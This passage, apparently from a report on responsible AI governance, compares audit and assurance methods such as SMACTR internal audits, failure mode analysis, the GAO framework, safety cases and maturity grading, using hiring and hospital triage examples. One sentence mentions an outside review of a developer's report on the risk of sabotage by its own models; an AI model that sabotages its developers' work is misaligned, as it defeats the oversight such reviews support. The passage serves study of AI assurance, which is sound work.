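Many more resources serve leaders if the count includes broader guidance. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023) covers documents that set out steps for an organisation to follow, such as risk management frameworks and impact assessments. It classifies 31 of its 45 entries as best suited to governance teams, which usually include executives, and 14 as best suited to teams that develop and run AI systems. Eighteen of the 31 governance documents are organised at least partly around the lifecycle, compared with three of the 14 for development teams.

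The contrast with Kuehnert and colleagues comes partly from definitions. Narayanan and Schoeberl assign compliance and oversight to governance teams, while Kuehnert and colleagues count compliance experts as designers and auditors as deployers. Some documents also appear in both collections. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that leaders lack concrete procedures more than advice. Neither type of team in the matrix includes the people a system affects. Narayanan and Schoeberl sorted frameworks by who inside an organisation would implement them, so they had no reason to include a category for applicants.

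Monitoring also looks different in high-level guidance. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) compared four documents that UK government departments often encounter: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the AI principles of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), the EU AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. It rated how fully each one covers four phases as "dense", "partial", "implicit" or "absent". "Dense" meant that the document explicitly described both an activity and how to carry it out.

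All the documents except the OECD principles got a "dense" rating for the period before deployment. For systems in use, the AI Act and the Playbook were rated "dense" and the other two "partial". The Act requires post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting, and the Playbook recommends dashboards, drift detection and periodic re-validation. So the guidance on monitoring is fairly detailed, even though relatively few responsible AI tools do it.

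The other two phases were rated lower. In "activation", a system goes live and its operators record its normal behaviour. The supermarket, for example, might record what share of each group its recruiters invite in the first month, so that it could spot a change later. The AI Act was rated "partial" for this phase and the others "implicit". "Closed-loop learning" means sharing lessons from one organisation's experience with others. For this phase, the Act and the Playbook were rated "partial", and the NIST and OECD documents "implicit".

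These two low scores should be read with some caution because Chakraborty did all the coding alone, chose the four phases, and was proposing a new model whose main claimed strengths are the two phases where existing documents scored worst. A document that doesn't treat activation as a separate phase was likely to score badly on it, even if it covers the same work under monitoring. The gap in shared learning is more convincing because none of the four documents establishes a mechanism for passing lessons from one public body to another.

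Chakraborty's comparison can't confirm the shortage at the value proposition stage. Its first phase includes everything before launch, so a document could be rated "dense" for long instructions on testing even if it had only a line or two on whether to build the system.

### What the counts leave open

Kuehnert and colleagues included only tools made specifically for responsible AI. This excludes business cases, staff interviews and ordinary drift monitors, though each could help at the stages that look neglected. Chakraborty notes that software engineers already have methods for setting baselines, detecting drift and handling incidents. The shortage of monitoring tools is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the count.

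The same argument is weaker for the value proposition stage. Ordinary planning methods are available to any large company, yet the firm that Kim and colleagues studied still built a document-tagging tool its employees hadn't asked for. A business case also usually covers what the company will gain, but it may leave out what happens to the people the company turns down.

Kuehnert and colleagues left out very narrow techniques, which would probably have made the middle of the lifecycle look even better supplied. They also left out high-level guidance, much of which is for leaders, and this made the gap in support for leaders look larger.

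A bigger problem is that different stages don't need the same number of tools. Several tools in the collection, including Aequitas, FairTest and AI Fairness 360, check or measure bias in broadly similar ways. Each adds to the count, but a team that has one may gain little from the others, while one well-designed community jury might serve many organisations. A low number is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than an empty cell, and the figures of 49 tools for modelling and 14 for value proposition don't show that modelling is three and a half times better served.

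A lifecycle stage can have many tools and still go unexamined in a particular company, because companies don't necessarily use the tools that exist. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI listed 939 entries in July 2025, after the latest review had removed some, and RAi UK found little evidence that any were widely used. Workshop participants said that organisations struggle to choose between similar tools and often don't know where one would fit into their work. Smaller companies find it hard to justify the cost. Many of the auditors Ojewale's team interviewed preferred to build their own tools, because the existing ones didn't suit their systems or because they wanted control over the evaluation.

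The two surveys also label tools differently, Kuehnert and colleagues by the stage a tool addresses and Ojewale and colleagues by the stage at which people use it. If the supermarket bought its hiring model and staff read the seller's model card just before deployment, labelling by use would make deployment look better supplied with tools, though the card wouldn't describe what recruiters do with the scores. Labelling by use suits someone choosing tools to use today, but labelling by the stage addressed is better for finding out which parts of a system's life go unexamined.

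The collections are also fairly old for the field. Ojewale's team stopped adding tools in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Kuehnert and colleagues included at least one tool for generative models, PyRIT, but they published in 2025. Newer tools such as Project Moonshot mostly test models, so including them would probably add more tools to stages that already have many. They would add less coverage of the value proposition stage or of the people a system affects.

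Generative AI also changes which existing tools an organisation can use. A company that licenses a language model usually can't choose the training data or the model's design, so many of the tools for those stages are useful only to the supplier. RAi UK lists the assurance of bought-in services among the parts of the lifecycle that toolkits often don't cover.

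## Internal audits that run alongside development

SMACTR, the internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed, follows a project from its first proposal to the decision to launch. The name stands for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A company's own auditors run it, while the product team supplies documents, answers questions and helps plan fixes.

| Stage | What the auditors start from | Documents it yields | Decision it informs |
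|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team's requirements and the company's declared principles | An ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment | Does this use fit the principles, and which harms need investigating? |
| Mapping | Existing project records and the people who worked on the system | A map of the people involved, a map of the system, interview findings and a first risk analysis | Which risks should the auditors test first? |
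| Artifact collection | Datasheets, model cards and design documents | A checklist of the required documents | Can testing start, or must the team fill gaps? |
| Testing | The ranked risks, the documents and the system itself | Test results and a chart of ethical risks | How likely and how serious is each failure? |
| Reflection | The test results and the principles from scoping | A final risk analysis, a repair plan, a design history file and a summary report | Should the company launch, repair or abandon the system? |

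At the supermarket, scoping would begin with the request for ranking software. The auditors would look at what happened when other employers used similar systems and ask who might lose out. Raji and colleagues want independent specialists and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because engineers can't reliably spot their own assumptions. A discussion of the project's purpose might well bring up the shift rota. But scoping mainly compares the idea with the company's values, so it may not catch a product that is ethical but useless.

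In the mapping stage, auditors interview the people who built the system. For example, one engineer might count anyone who stays a year as a good hire, while another treats a transfer to a different shop as the end of a job. Each choice is defensible, but together they label people who transfer within their first year as bad hires. A model card might not mention either choice.

Documents are often missing or scattered across teams, so in some companies the auditors can require the product team to write them, or can write them without the team. The auditors then test the system with inputs designed to trigger the failures they consider most important. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. SMACTR has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues accept that a technical team will want to know how close to equal performance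 is close enough, but they leave that to future standards.

### What SMACTR borrows from other industries

SMACTR includes two practices from aerospace, design checklists and the tracing of each requirement to its source and to the part of the system that meets it. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklist items because they encourage box-ticking, and prefer to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

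Internal audits borrow from medical-device makers the idea that a product's intended use determines how much scrutiny it needs, so a brain implant needs far more than a tongue depressor. They also borrow the industry's design history file, which records the decisions, reviews and changes made during development. They borrow from finance the practice of letting auditors examine any record, interview anyone and ask at each step what could go wrong.

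SMACTR borrows documentation practices from medical-device makers, which US law requires to have auditable design procedures. Companies adopt SMACTR voluntarily, however, and can stop using it when a deadline approaches.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a design could fail before anyone relies on it. Each entry describes a failure, its cause and its effect. SMACTR's auditors start the list during mapping, update it after testing and finish it during reflection. They rank each risk as high, mid or low by combining its severity with its likelihood. They draw severity from the impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from the tests.

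Here is an invented row for the hiring system:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters pass over recommended applicants with a gap in employment | The form shows the gap, and recruiters take it as a sign of unreliability | People who took time off to care for someone miss out on interviews | High | High | High |

The auditors estimate the likelihood by giving one group of recruiters 200 application forms from recommended applicants and another group the same forms with a year's gap added to each. The first group invites 180 applicants to interview and the second invites 140, so one applicant in five loses an interview because of the gap. The single-stage tools missed this kind of failure. SMACTR can catch it because the final risk analysis covers how people will actually use the system, but only if someone thinks to add a row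 for it.

In many versions of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts score a failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* does this for an AI system in a clinic. A hardware failure gets 5, because it is rare and staff would notice it at once. A wrong prediction from an unstable model gets 240, largely because staff would probably not notice it.

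The supermarket might score its row 7 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, since rejected applicants rarely learn why:

7 × 6 × 9 = 378

If the chain starts comparing recommendations with invitations every month, the detection score might fall to 3 and the total to 126, even if the recruiters behave as before. SMACTR's chart doesn't rate detection, so it could give a hidden failure the same rank as an obvious one.

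A team that works strictly down the list of totals may also deal with a less harmful failure first. In the clinic's table, a miscommunication that leads to the wrong treatment has the maximum severity of 10 but a total of 20, while unsuitable input to the model has a severity of 5 and a total of 30. Raji and colleagues recommend supplementing risk ratings with open "what if" questions, partly because ratings can miss social and ethical harms.

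### How an audit can stop a launch

Raji and colleagues illustrate SMACTR with two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the smile detector works less well for some groups. The company could go ahead after retraining the detector on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

The other project is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. Too many false alarms would overwhelm staff and could separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors must also ask whether the team can make the repairs that such a risky system needs, and the project "may be stalled or even cancelled".

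The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders, who make that decision and may be reluctant to write off the money already spent. SMACTR doesn't cover how a company chooses which systems to audit, so a project could avoid an unwelcome finding by never being audited.

### What SMACTR leaves after launch

SMACTR has no monitoring stage. Raji and colleagues say that adversarial testing of launched products can be good practice, and note that medical-device makers watch for safety problems after a sale. But they don't specify who should check an AI system after launch, how often, or what result should lead the company to withdraw it. When the supermarket opens its warehouses and the applicants change, the audit report will still describe the system as it was before launch.

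The two validated tools that cover all nine lifecycle stages in Kuehnert and colleagues' survey deal with this period more fully.

### The GAO framework

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. Its 31 practices are grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for the organisation and instructions for an auditor, typically to collect and review documents and interview the people involved. Both internal auditors and outside assessors can use the framework.

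To write the framework, GAO held a forum with 23 experts, conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. It counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources called it important. It then validated the draft by asking the forum participants and its own specialists for comments. This kind of review can catch mistakes and omissions. But many of the reviewers had contributed ideas to the framework, and their approval doesn't show that an audit based on it finds real problems.

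### Microsoft's fairness checklist

The *AI Fairness Checklist* is for product teams rather than auditors. It has six stages, from "Envision" to "Evolve", and suggests when to use each one, such as at a design review or just before launch.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people handled fairness at work. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some Microsoft colleagues drafted a checklist. In two rounds of workshops, 38 of the practitioners suggested changes and marked the items that would be especially easy or hard to implement. The second round also used storyboards of the checklist succeeding and failing in a company.

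Fairness work depended heavily on a few committed people, who risked their reputations by slowing a product down. One participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Participants thought a checklist could make it normal to raise fairness concerns if leaders supported it and it fitted into teams' existing meetings.

They also worried that teams would tick the boxes without thinking, or would game any numerical target. They therefore set no thresholds in the checklist and asked teams to "scrutinize" their plans. Without thresholds, the checklist is harder to game, but it is also harder to say that a team has failed it.

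Participants expected consulting affected groups and monitoring fairness after launch to be especially difficult. Even teams that tested for fairness before launch typically had no process for checking it later. The study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted and feared, but it doesn't show that the checklist makes products fairer, because Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried it with working teams.

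### What the two tools ask at each end of the lifecycle

| | GAO framework | Microsoft checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | What problem should the system solve? Does it do the job better than conventional methods, including on cost, ethics and equity? | Should the system exist, and does it need AI? Would any affected group prefer not to have it, and what would they want instead? |
| Monitoring | How much drift is acceptable? Did staff record problems and corrections? Is the system still needed, when should it retire, and would it work elsewhere? | Is the system affecting groups nobody expected? Does it still meet its fairness criteria? What feedback are people giving? Should the team roll it back or shut it down? |

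For the hiring system, a GAO auditor would look for evidence that ranking software would do more good than the chain's existing methods. A team following Microsoft's checklist would ask applicants and recruiters whether they wanted the software at all and, if it couldn't resolve their objections, would "consider aborting development". Either check might have stopped the document-tagging tool that nobody had asked for.

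GAO's approach to monitoring is more demanding than Microsoft's checklist because the organisation has to decide in advance how much change it will tolerate and regularly reassess whether the system is worth having. One forum participant gave the example of a model trained on 2019 traffic data, which might have been of little use during the pandemic in 2020. Microsoft's checklist puts more emphasis on feedback from the people affected, but it covers only fairness, so a hiring screen that worked equally badly for all applicants could pass.

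### Access before launch

Internal auditors' access to code, data and staff matters most before launch, when the company can still change the product before it hurts anyone. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) shows how much outside auditors can miss. Its researchers worked outside the social media company with only part of its code, and they had to list the points they couldn't get past without access to engineers or undisclosed settings. SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages are supposed to provide both.

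However, a company can choose to give outsiders more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a model and see its answers, and proposes a method for deciding how much more access they need. The access argument therefore partly supports opening the company's records to outsiders.

In-house auditors still have some advantages. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that these auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company's secure systems. In-house auditors also learn how teams really work and can check later whether a team made the fixes it promised.

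### Conflicts of interest, private principles and private findings

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors find it hard to be objective about their own employer, and that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. Gomez and colleagues describe some safeguards. Auditors can report directly to the board, work separately from the product and safety teams, and wait before auditing anything they helped design.

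These measures protect auditors from pressure by product managers trying to meet deadlines, but the board also wants the company to do well. A company can bring in outside specialists to work alongside its own auditors, although they may not see everything either. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly.

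Another weakness of SMACTR is that it audits a company against the company's own principles, so a company with vague principles can pass more easily than one with strict principles. The supermarket's auditors can't determine from "We treat applicants fairly" whether a selection ratio of 0.90 is acceptable. Raji and colleagues defend the choice as a starting point while formal standards are lacking, and they also allow for outside expectations. That was reasonable in 2020, but auditors can now draw on more external criteria.

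The findings also go mainly to people inside the company. Raji and colleagues reply that the audit leaves documents that outside auditors could use later. SMACTR doesn't require the company to hand these over, though, so a rejected applicant might never learn that an audit had predicted the problem.

Development can also move too fast for audits. Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", while a practitioner in Madaio and colleagues' study said "I get paid to go fast". Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases of the most advanced AI models, a pace at which a company would make about three releases for every annual audit. They suggest annual audits for slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a launch, and more frequent checks of the models themselves.

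### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that companies carry out audits like SMACTR. When Schuett wrote *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), none of the companies building the most advanced models seemed to have one. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence of assurance that covered a whole company's governance and controls, rather than particular models or security systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may encourage more assurance of this kind. Companies that sign the code can choose who assesses how they manage the most serious risks, but they must make someone responsible for the assessment and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

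The US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* is a working tool based on a similar idea, a self-assessment that teams return to throughout a project. For teams developing or buying a system, it includes questions about whether the requirements provide access for auditing the model and whether the budget covers continuous monitoring, routine audits and eventual retirement. These questions are useful to settle before signing a contract, but the toolkit's existence doesn't show how often teams answer them or change their plans as a result.

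Secrecy may explain part of the gap in the evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that most AI audits are internal, so the public doesn't always hear about them. Its successful examples include a study that exposed errors in commercial facial analysis and a public contest to find bias in Twitter's image-cropping software, both of which relied on outsiders. An internal audit might leave no public trace, whether it stopped a bad product or approved it.

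## Assurance cases that link claims to evidence

After an internal audit, a company has test results, interview notes and risk ratings, but someone must still decide whether they justify a launch. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision in writing so that others can check it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. Safety cases formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and other fields (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

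### The parts of an assurance case

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) define the parts of an assurance case while building one for a simulation of UK airspace. The top claim states what the system achieves. The context limits that claim by describing the system, its users and its setting. Sub-claims break the top claim into statements that someone can check, and the argument gives the reasons they are enough to support it. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims. The team also records its assumptions and its doubts, which specialists call "defeaters".

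Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants a model to sort arriving adults into "urgent" and "can wait". A nurse will review every "can wait" result and may change it to "urgent", but may not change "urgent" to "can wait". Nurses working without the model wrongly tell 2% of urgent patients to wait. The hospital's top claim is that this rate will be no higher with the model.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
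|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 4% of urgent patients | It missed 37 of 1,000 urgent patients (3.7%) in records the developers had not used |
| Nurses correct at least half of those misses | In a simulation, nurses corrected 110 of 200 (55%) |
| The hospital will notice if either figure gets worse | A monitoring plan, and a rehearsal in which staff spotted a simulated decline |

Multiplication links the first two sub-claims to the top claim. If the model misses 4% of urgent patients and nurses correct half of those misses, 2% of urgent patients wait by mistake. The third sub-claim covers the time after launch. The case also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test records.

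A checklist might have three similar items: test the model, train the nurses and monitor the results. The team could tick all three without working out how many misses the nurses would need to catch. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* similarly distinguishes following set technical standards from showing that a team has understood and dealt with the relevant risks.

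### When the patients change

The model's 37 misses were not evenly spread. It missed 27 of the 900 urgent patients under 75 (3%) and 10 of the 100 older ones (10%). A year after launch, a nearby hospital closes its emergency department, and the share of urgent patients aged 75 or over rises from 10% to 40%. The model performs as well as before for each age group, but its overall miss rate is now:

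(0.6 × 3%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 5.8%

If nurses still correct 55% of the misses, 2.6% of urgent patients wait by mistake, and the top claim is false. The test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the first sub-claim because the records don't represent the people who now come to the hospital.

The team could have worked out in advance when this would happen. If *s* is the share of urgent patients aged 75 or over, the miss rate is 3% + (7% × *s*), which exceeds 4% when *s* exceeds one-seventh, or about 14%. The case should list that figure as a trigger for revision. Other triggers might be a new version of the model, a cut in nursing staff or an unforeseen serious error.

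When the share passes 14%, the hospital could immediately return patients 75 and over to nurse-only triage. The claim would then cover only patients under 75, with about 1.4% of urgent patients in that group made to wait by mistake, and the developers could retrain and retest the model for older patients. The original case was also weaker than it looked, because the model would have failed before launch if the hospital had applied the 4% limit to each age group.

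### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case alongside a model. The guidance, from the University of York, has six stages. At the end of each one, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern.

**Scoping.** The team starts with the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the model must help to meet. In cancer screening, this depends partly on how closely a clinician checks the results. Scoping produces the top claim, that the machine-learning component meets its share of the requirements in the setting described. The argument rests on the stated assumption that those requirements were set correctly.

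**Requirements.** The team then turns the original requirements into measurable ones. For a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians" might become a rule that the box the model draws around a person is at most 10% larger than necessary. For cancer screening, the team might set true and false positive rates after considering how well human experts perform. This stage adds the claims that the measurable requirements capture the original ones and that the model meets the measurable requirements. Expert review or simulation can support the first claim, and the later stages support the second.

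**Data management.** The team claims that the data is good enough for developing and checking the model. It sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and has to justify any gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Completeness is often unattainable. For example, a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction would need data for 16,856 combinations.

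During model learning, developers record why they chose a type of model and its settings, and they test candidate models on data not used for training. These records and test results support the claim that they developed the model soundly.

**Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail, using data the developers have never seen. They can also use mathematical proof, but a proof that a network tolerates tiny changes to an image's pixels is little evidence that it will work in rain. The results support the claim that the model meets each safety requirement.

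**Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and plans for the errors it expects. The team must also keep checking that the assumptions made in earlier stages still hold. For example, if the developers of a pedestrian detector assumed daylight, the car should return control to the driver when it gets dark. The final claim is that the installed system meets its safety requirements and will continue to meet them. The triage model's 14% trigger would belong in this stage.

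AMLAS begins after someone has decided to use machine learning, so it doesn't cover the value proposition. It also deals only with safety, and mainly with models that developers train on labelled data before launch. York later published SACE, its guidance for whole systems. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, an AMLAS case fits inside the larger SACE case.

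Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held three one-hour workshops on AMLAS with each of two healthcare companies. One company's model helps read mammograms, and the other's identifies patients likely to need unplanned care. Both companies already did much of the work that AMLAS requires, but they judged safety mostly from performance figures, without explicitly tracing those figures back to the wider system's safety requirements. One aimed for a score above 0.80 on a common measure of how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, but a model could reach that score and still perform badly for older patients.

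The workshops also did not settle where a shift in the patient population, the problem that breaks the triage case, fits among AMLAS's four data properties. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was clearly useful in healthcare but needed extra guidance. However, two companies are a small sample, and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and the review.

### One argument for safety, security, performance and law

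*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader top claim for US defence systems. Within its defined scope, a system must "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle", so a safe system that doesn't achieve those outcomes would fail.

Defence offices usually assess safety, cybersecurity, performance and legal compliance separately, so a system can pass every review with a serious weakness that none of them covers. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts and a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws. Neither considers that an enemy could feed the robot misleading sensor data and make it move dangerously. In a single assurance case, the claim that the robot moves safely would need a sub-claim about hostile inputs, and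 a reviewer could see that no evidence supported that sub-claim. Combining the reviews should also save developers from repeating tests and writing several versions of the same report.

The framework has three phases. In the first, the team describes the need for the system, defines the claims, and decides what evidence will support them and who can accept the case. In the second, it assesses and improves the system until those people accept the top claim. In the third, it maintains assurance by monitoring the system and managing changes. The team must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when it discovers an unexpected risk.

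Kapusta and colleagues set no thresholds for performance or risk, prescribe no test methods and assign no roles. Developers set the acceptance criteria, so a system could pass easily if the criteria were weak, much as it could in SMACTR if the company's principles were vague. Kapusta and colleagues say programmes need more detailed steps before they can apply the framework, and they report no trial of it.

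### Fairness and other goals

The structure of an assurance case can be used for goals other than safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness, sustainability and explainability, and argues that the people involved must take part for the result to be legitimate. This work became Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method and free online platform from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York. According to the Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the platform includes training materials, a tool for drawing cases, and a public collection of cases and reusable arguments. Users can comment on individual claims or pieces of evidence.

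*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) sketches a TEA case for software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The top claim is that the software is fair. One sub-claim is that a suitably diverse team planned it, and meeting records could support this. Another is that the developers chose appropriate statistical measures of fairness, and test results can show whether the model satisfied them. Kaas and colleagues also want the case to cover clinicians, who might lose skills if they rely on the software too much.

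The software's developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. A fairness case would need evidence that this selection did not leave out particular kinds of patients, such as those who rarely see a doctor. A fairness toolkit that tested only the selected records couldn't reveal such an omission. Kaas and colleagues offer their map of fairness claims as a proof of concept, so it doesn't establish that the software is fair.

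A TEA case can be useful before it is finished. Keane and colleagues use theirs to list the evidence they still need for their airspace simulation and the thresholds that evidence must meet, and they don't yet claim to have assured the simulation.

### Uses in healthcare and advanced AI

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires clinical safety cases for health software. One mandatory standard applies before an NHS organisation buys a product, and another applies before it deploys the product. But there was no public data on how many products met these standards when Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues contacted 239 NHS organisations for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025).

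*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that uses explanations of a model's predictions as evidence in clinical safety cases. It also covers ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical-imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. When performance falls or results disagree, clinical administrators can review the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring. The triage model's third sub-claim needs this kind of evidence.

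Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for advanced models. Feakins and colleagues object that research on such cases concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that aircraft engineers judge a plane safe based on decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They argue that a safety case should likewise start early in development and continue until the system is retired.

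### Bias, omissions, cost and values

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore treats confirmation bias as a natural concern, and notes that outside reviewers tend to join near the end. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An assurance case diagram can hide this kind of mistake because it shows only the hazards that someone considered.

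*Assurance 2.0* recommends searching systematically for defeaters throughout the work, and even building a counter-case that argues the top claim is false. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a series of missed strokes at the triage hospital. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as doctors having mislabelled the test records. An undercutting defeater, such as the change in patients' ages, challenges the reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

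There is little evidence about how well this works. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers only six safety arguments, drawn from a search of two decades of publications and from its authors' own cases. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that teams record defeaters inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit. They propose a standard card for recording who raised a doubt, where it applies, how the team dealt with it and what should reopen it. They tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users.

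Another objection is the amount of work assurance cases require. AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system. A company in Laher and colleagues' review warned that engineers might see safety as "additional work". Reusing documents and argument patterns should reduce this work, but Kapusta and colleagues give no figures for the savings they expect.

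A case that nobody updates can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely approves a system. Automatic monitoring helps. For example, the braking system's case includes a check for inputs unlike the system's training data. But Gohar and colleagues point out that monitoring frameworks depend on triggers specified in advance. The triage hospital's age trigger would not detect a new infection with unfamiliar symptoms, so staff would still need a way to report problems and reopen the case.

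Some values are also hard to measure. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) says that metrics can help with technical properties and algorithmic fairness, but places accountability in a separate, social category. TEA allows for this by accepting documents as evidence. Minutes can show that patients attended a design meeting, but not that anyone acted on what they said. Patients can point out that weakness if they can read the case, but the team decides who can see the case on the TEA platform.

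## Third-party assurance with interviews and maturity grades

The framework that Kim and colleagues designed at Carnegie Mellon University has an outside assessor evaluate a system, rather than leaving its team to make the case for it. The assessor interviews the team, collects its data, code and documents, and grades the team's work against a fixed rubric. The organisation receives a report with one of four overall ratings and a list of recommended improvements.

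### Five requirements

Kim and colleagues began with five requirements, each of which responds to a weakness in existing tools.

| Requirement | Weakness in existing tools | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Examine both process and outcome | Research on auditing companies' governance and research on auditing models have developed separately | Two grades for every topic |
| Cover all stages and roles | Most tools serve technical staff in the middle stages | Interview questions for six roles |
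| Give clear instructions | High-level guidance is hard to apply, especially for people without technical training | Set questions, a rubric and a report template |
| Recommend concrete improvements | The main standards, such as the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, are broad | A description of what the next grade up requires |
| Show evidence of usability and effectiveness | About two-thirds of tools have no such evidence | Pilots on two systems and interviews with six experts |

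Anyone can check most of these requirements by reading the framework. The last one depends on how the framework performs in use, and Kim and colleagues call their own evidence on this exploratory.

### Choosing whom to interview

The assessor first identifies the people in each role, from leaders to impacted communities, then uses a responsibility assignment matrix to help decide which stages to ask each person about. This common project-management chart has a row for each role and a column for each stage. Each cell shows how a role is involved in a stage, typically whether its members do the work, answer for it, give advice or are only told about it. At the supermarket, developers would do the statistical modelling, and recruiters might give advice on the value proposition.

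Kim and colleagues left the matrix's cells blank because responsibilities differ between systems. But a team can get the top grade for consulting people only if each group's involvement matches the matrix, so whoever fills it in sets part of the standard. If the supermarket's leaders decided that recruiters only needed to hear about the value proposition, a single email might be enough. It would be safer for the assessor to fill in the matrix, or at least to challenge the leaders' version.

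### The interviews

The *interview protocol* starts with general questions for each stage, such as who should own the key decisions and what the interviewee would change, followed by questions for particular roles. The assessor asks leaders, "Did you formally assess the value of this AI system?" The assessor also asks developers how they chose the model and its performance metrics, and deployers how they would know when to withdraw it.

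The assessor asks end-users how they use the model's output to make a decision. At the supermarket, a recruiter might say that she reads the whole form and worries about gaps in employment. The assessor could then compare the model's recommendations with the recruiters' invitations and find the ratio of 0.70 that the single-stage tools missed.

Of the protocol's 41 main questions for particular roles, 38 are for leaders, designers, developers and deployers, one is for end-users, and two are for impacted communities. The questions for impacted communities don't relate to any particular stage, because these people may know less about the model. But a rejected applicant doesn't need to understand the model to explain that a gap in employment often means someone was caring for a relative.

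Some important questions are also optional, and assessors ask them only if there is time. These include which alternatives to AI leaders considered and whom they consulted about the value proposition. The firm that built the document-tagging tool nobody wanted needed to answer both. The general questions might have revealed the same problem, but even an assessor with only an hour should probably ask these two.

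### Grading process and outcome

The assessor also collects the data, the models, any documentation and the source code, including any code the team used to analyse its results. The report template, *AI Assurance Report*, bases process grades on the interviews and outcome grades on the other materials, so a process grade depends heavily on what people say they did. Interviewing several people separately makes it harder for a team to describe a careful process that never took place, and dated records would also help.

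The rubric, called the *maturity matrix*, combines the lifecycle stages into five groups and divides these into 41 subcategories. Each subcategory gets one grade for process and one for outcome, so a full assessment has 82 grades. Grades are 1 (Lagging), 2 (Basic), 3 (Intermediate) or 4 (Industry-Leading). The table below paraphrases the subcategory on alternatives to the proposed system.

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
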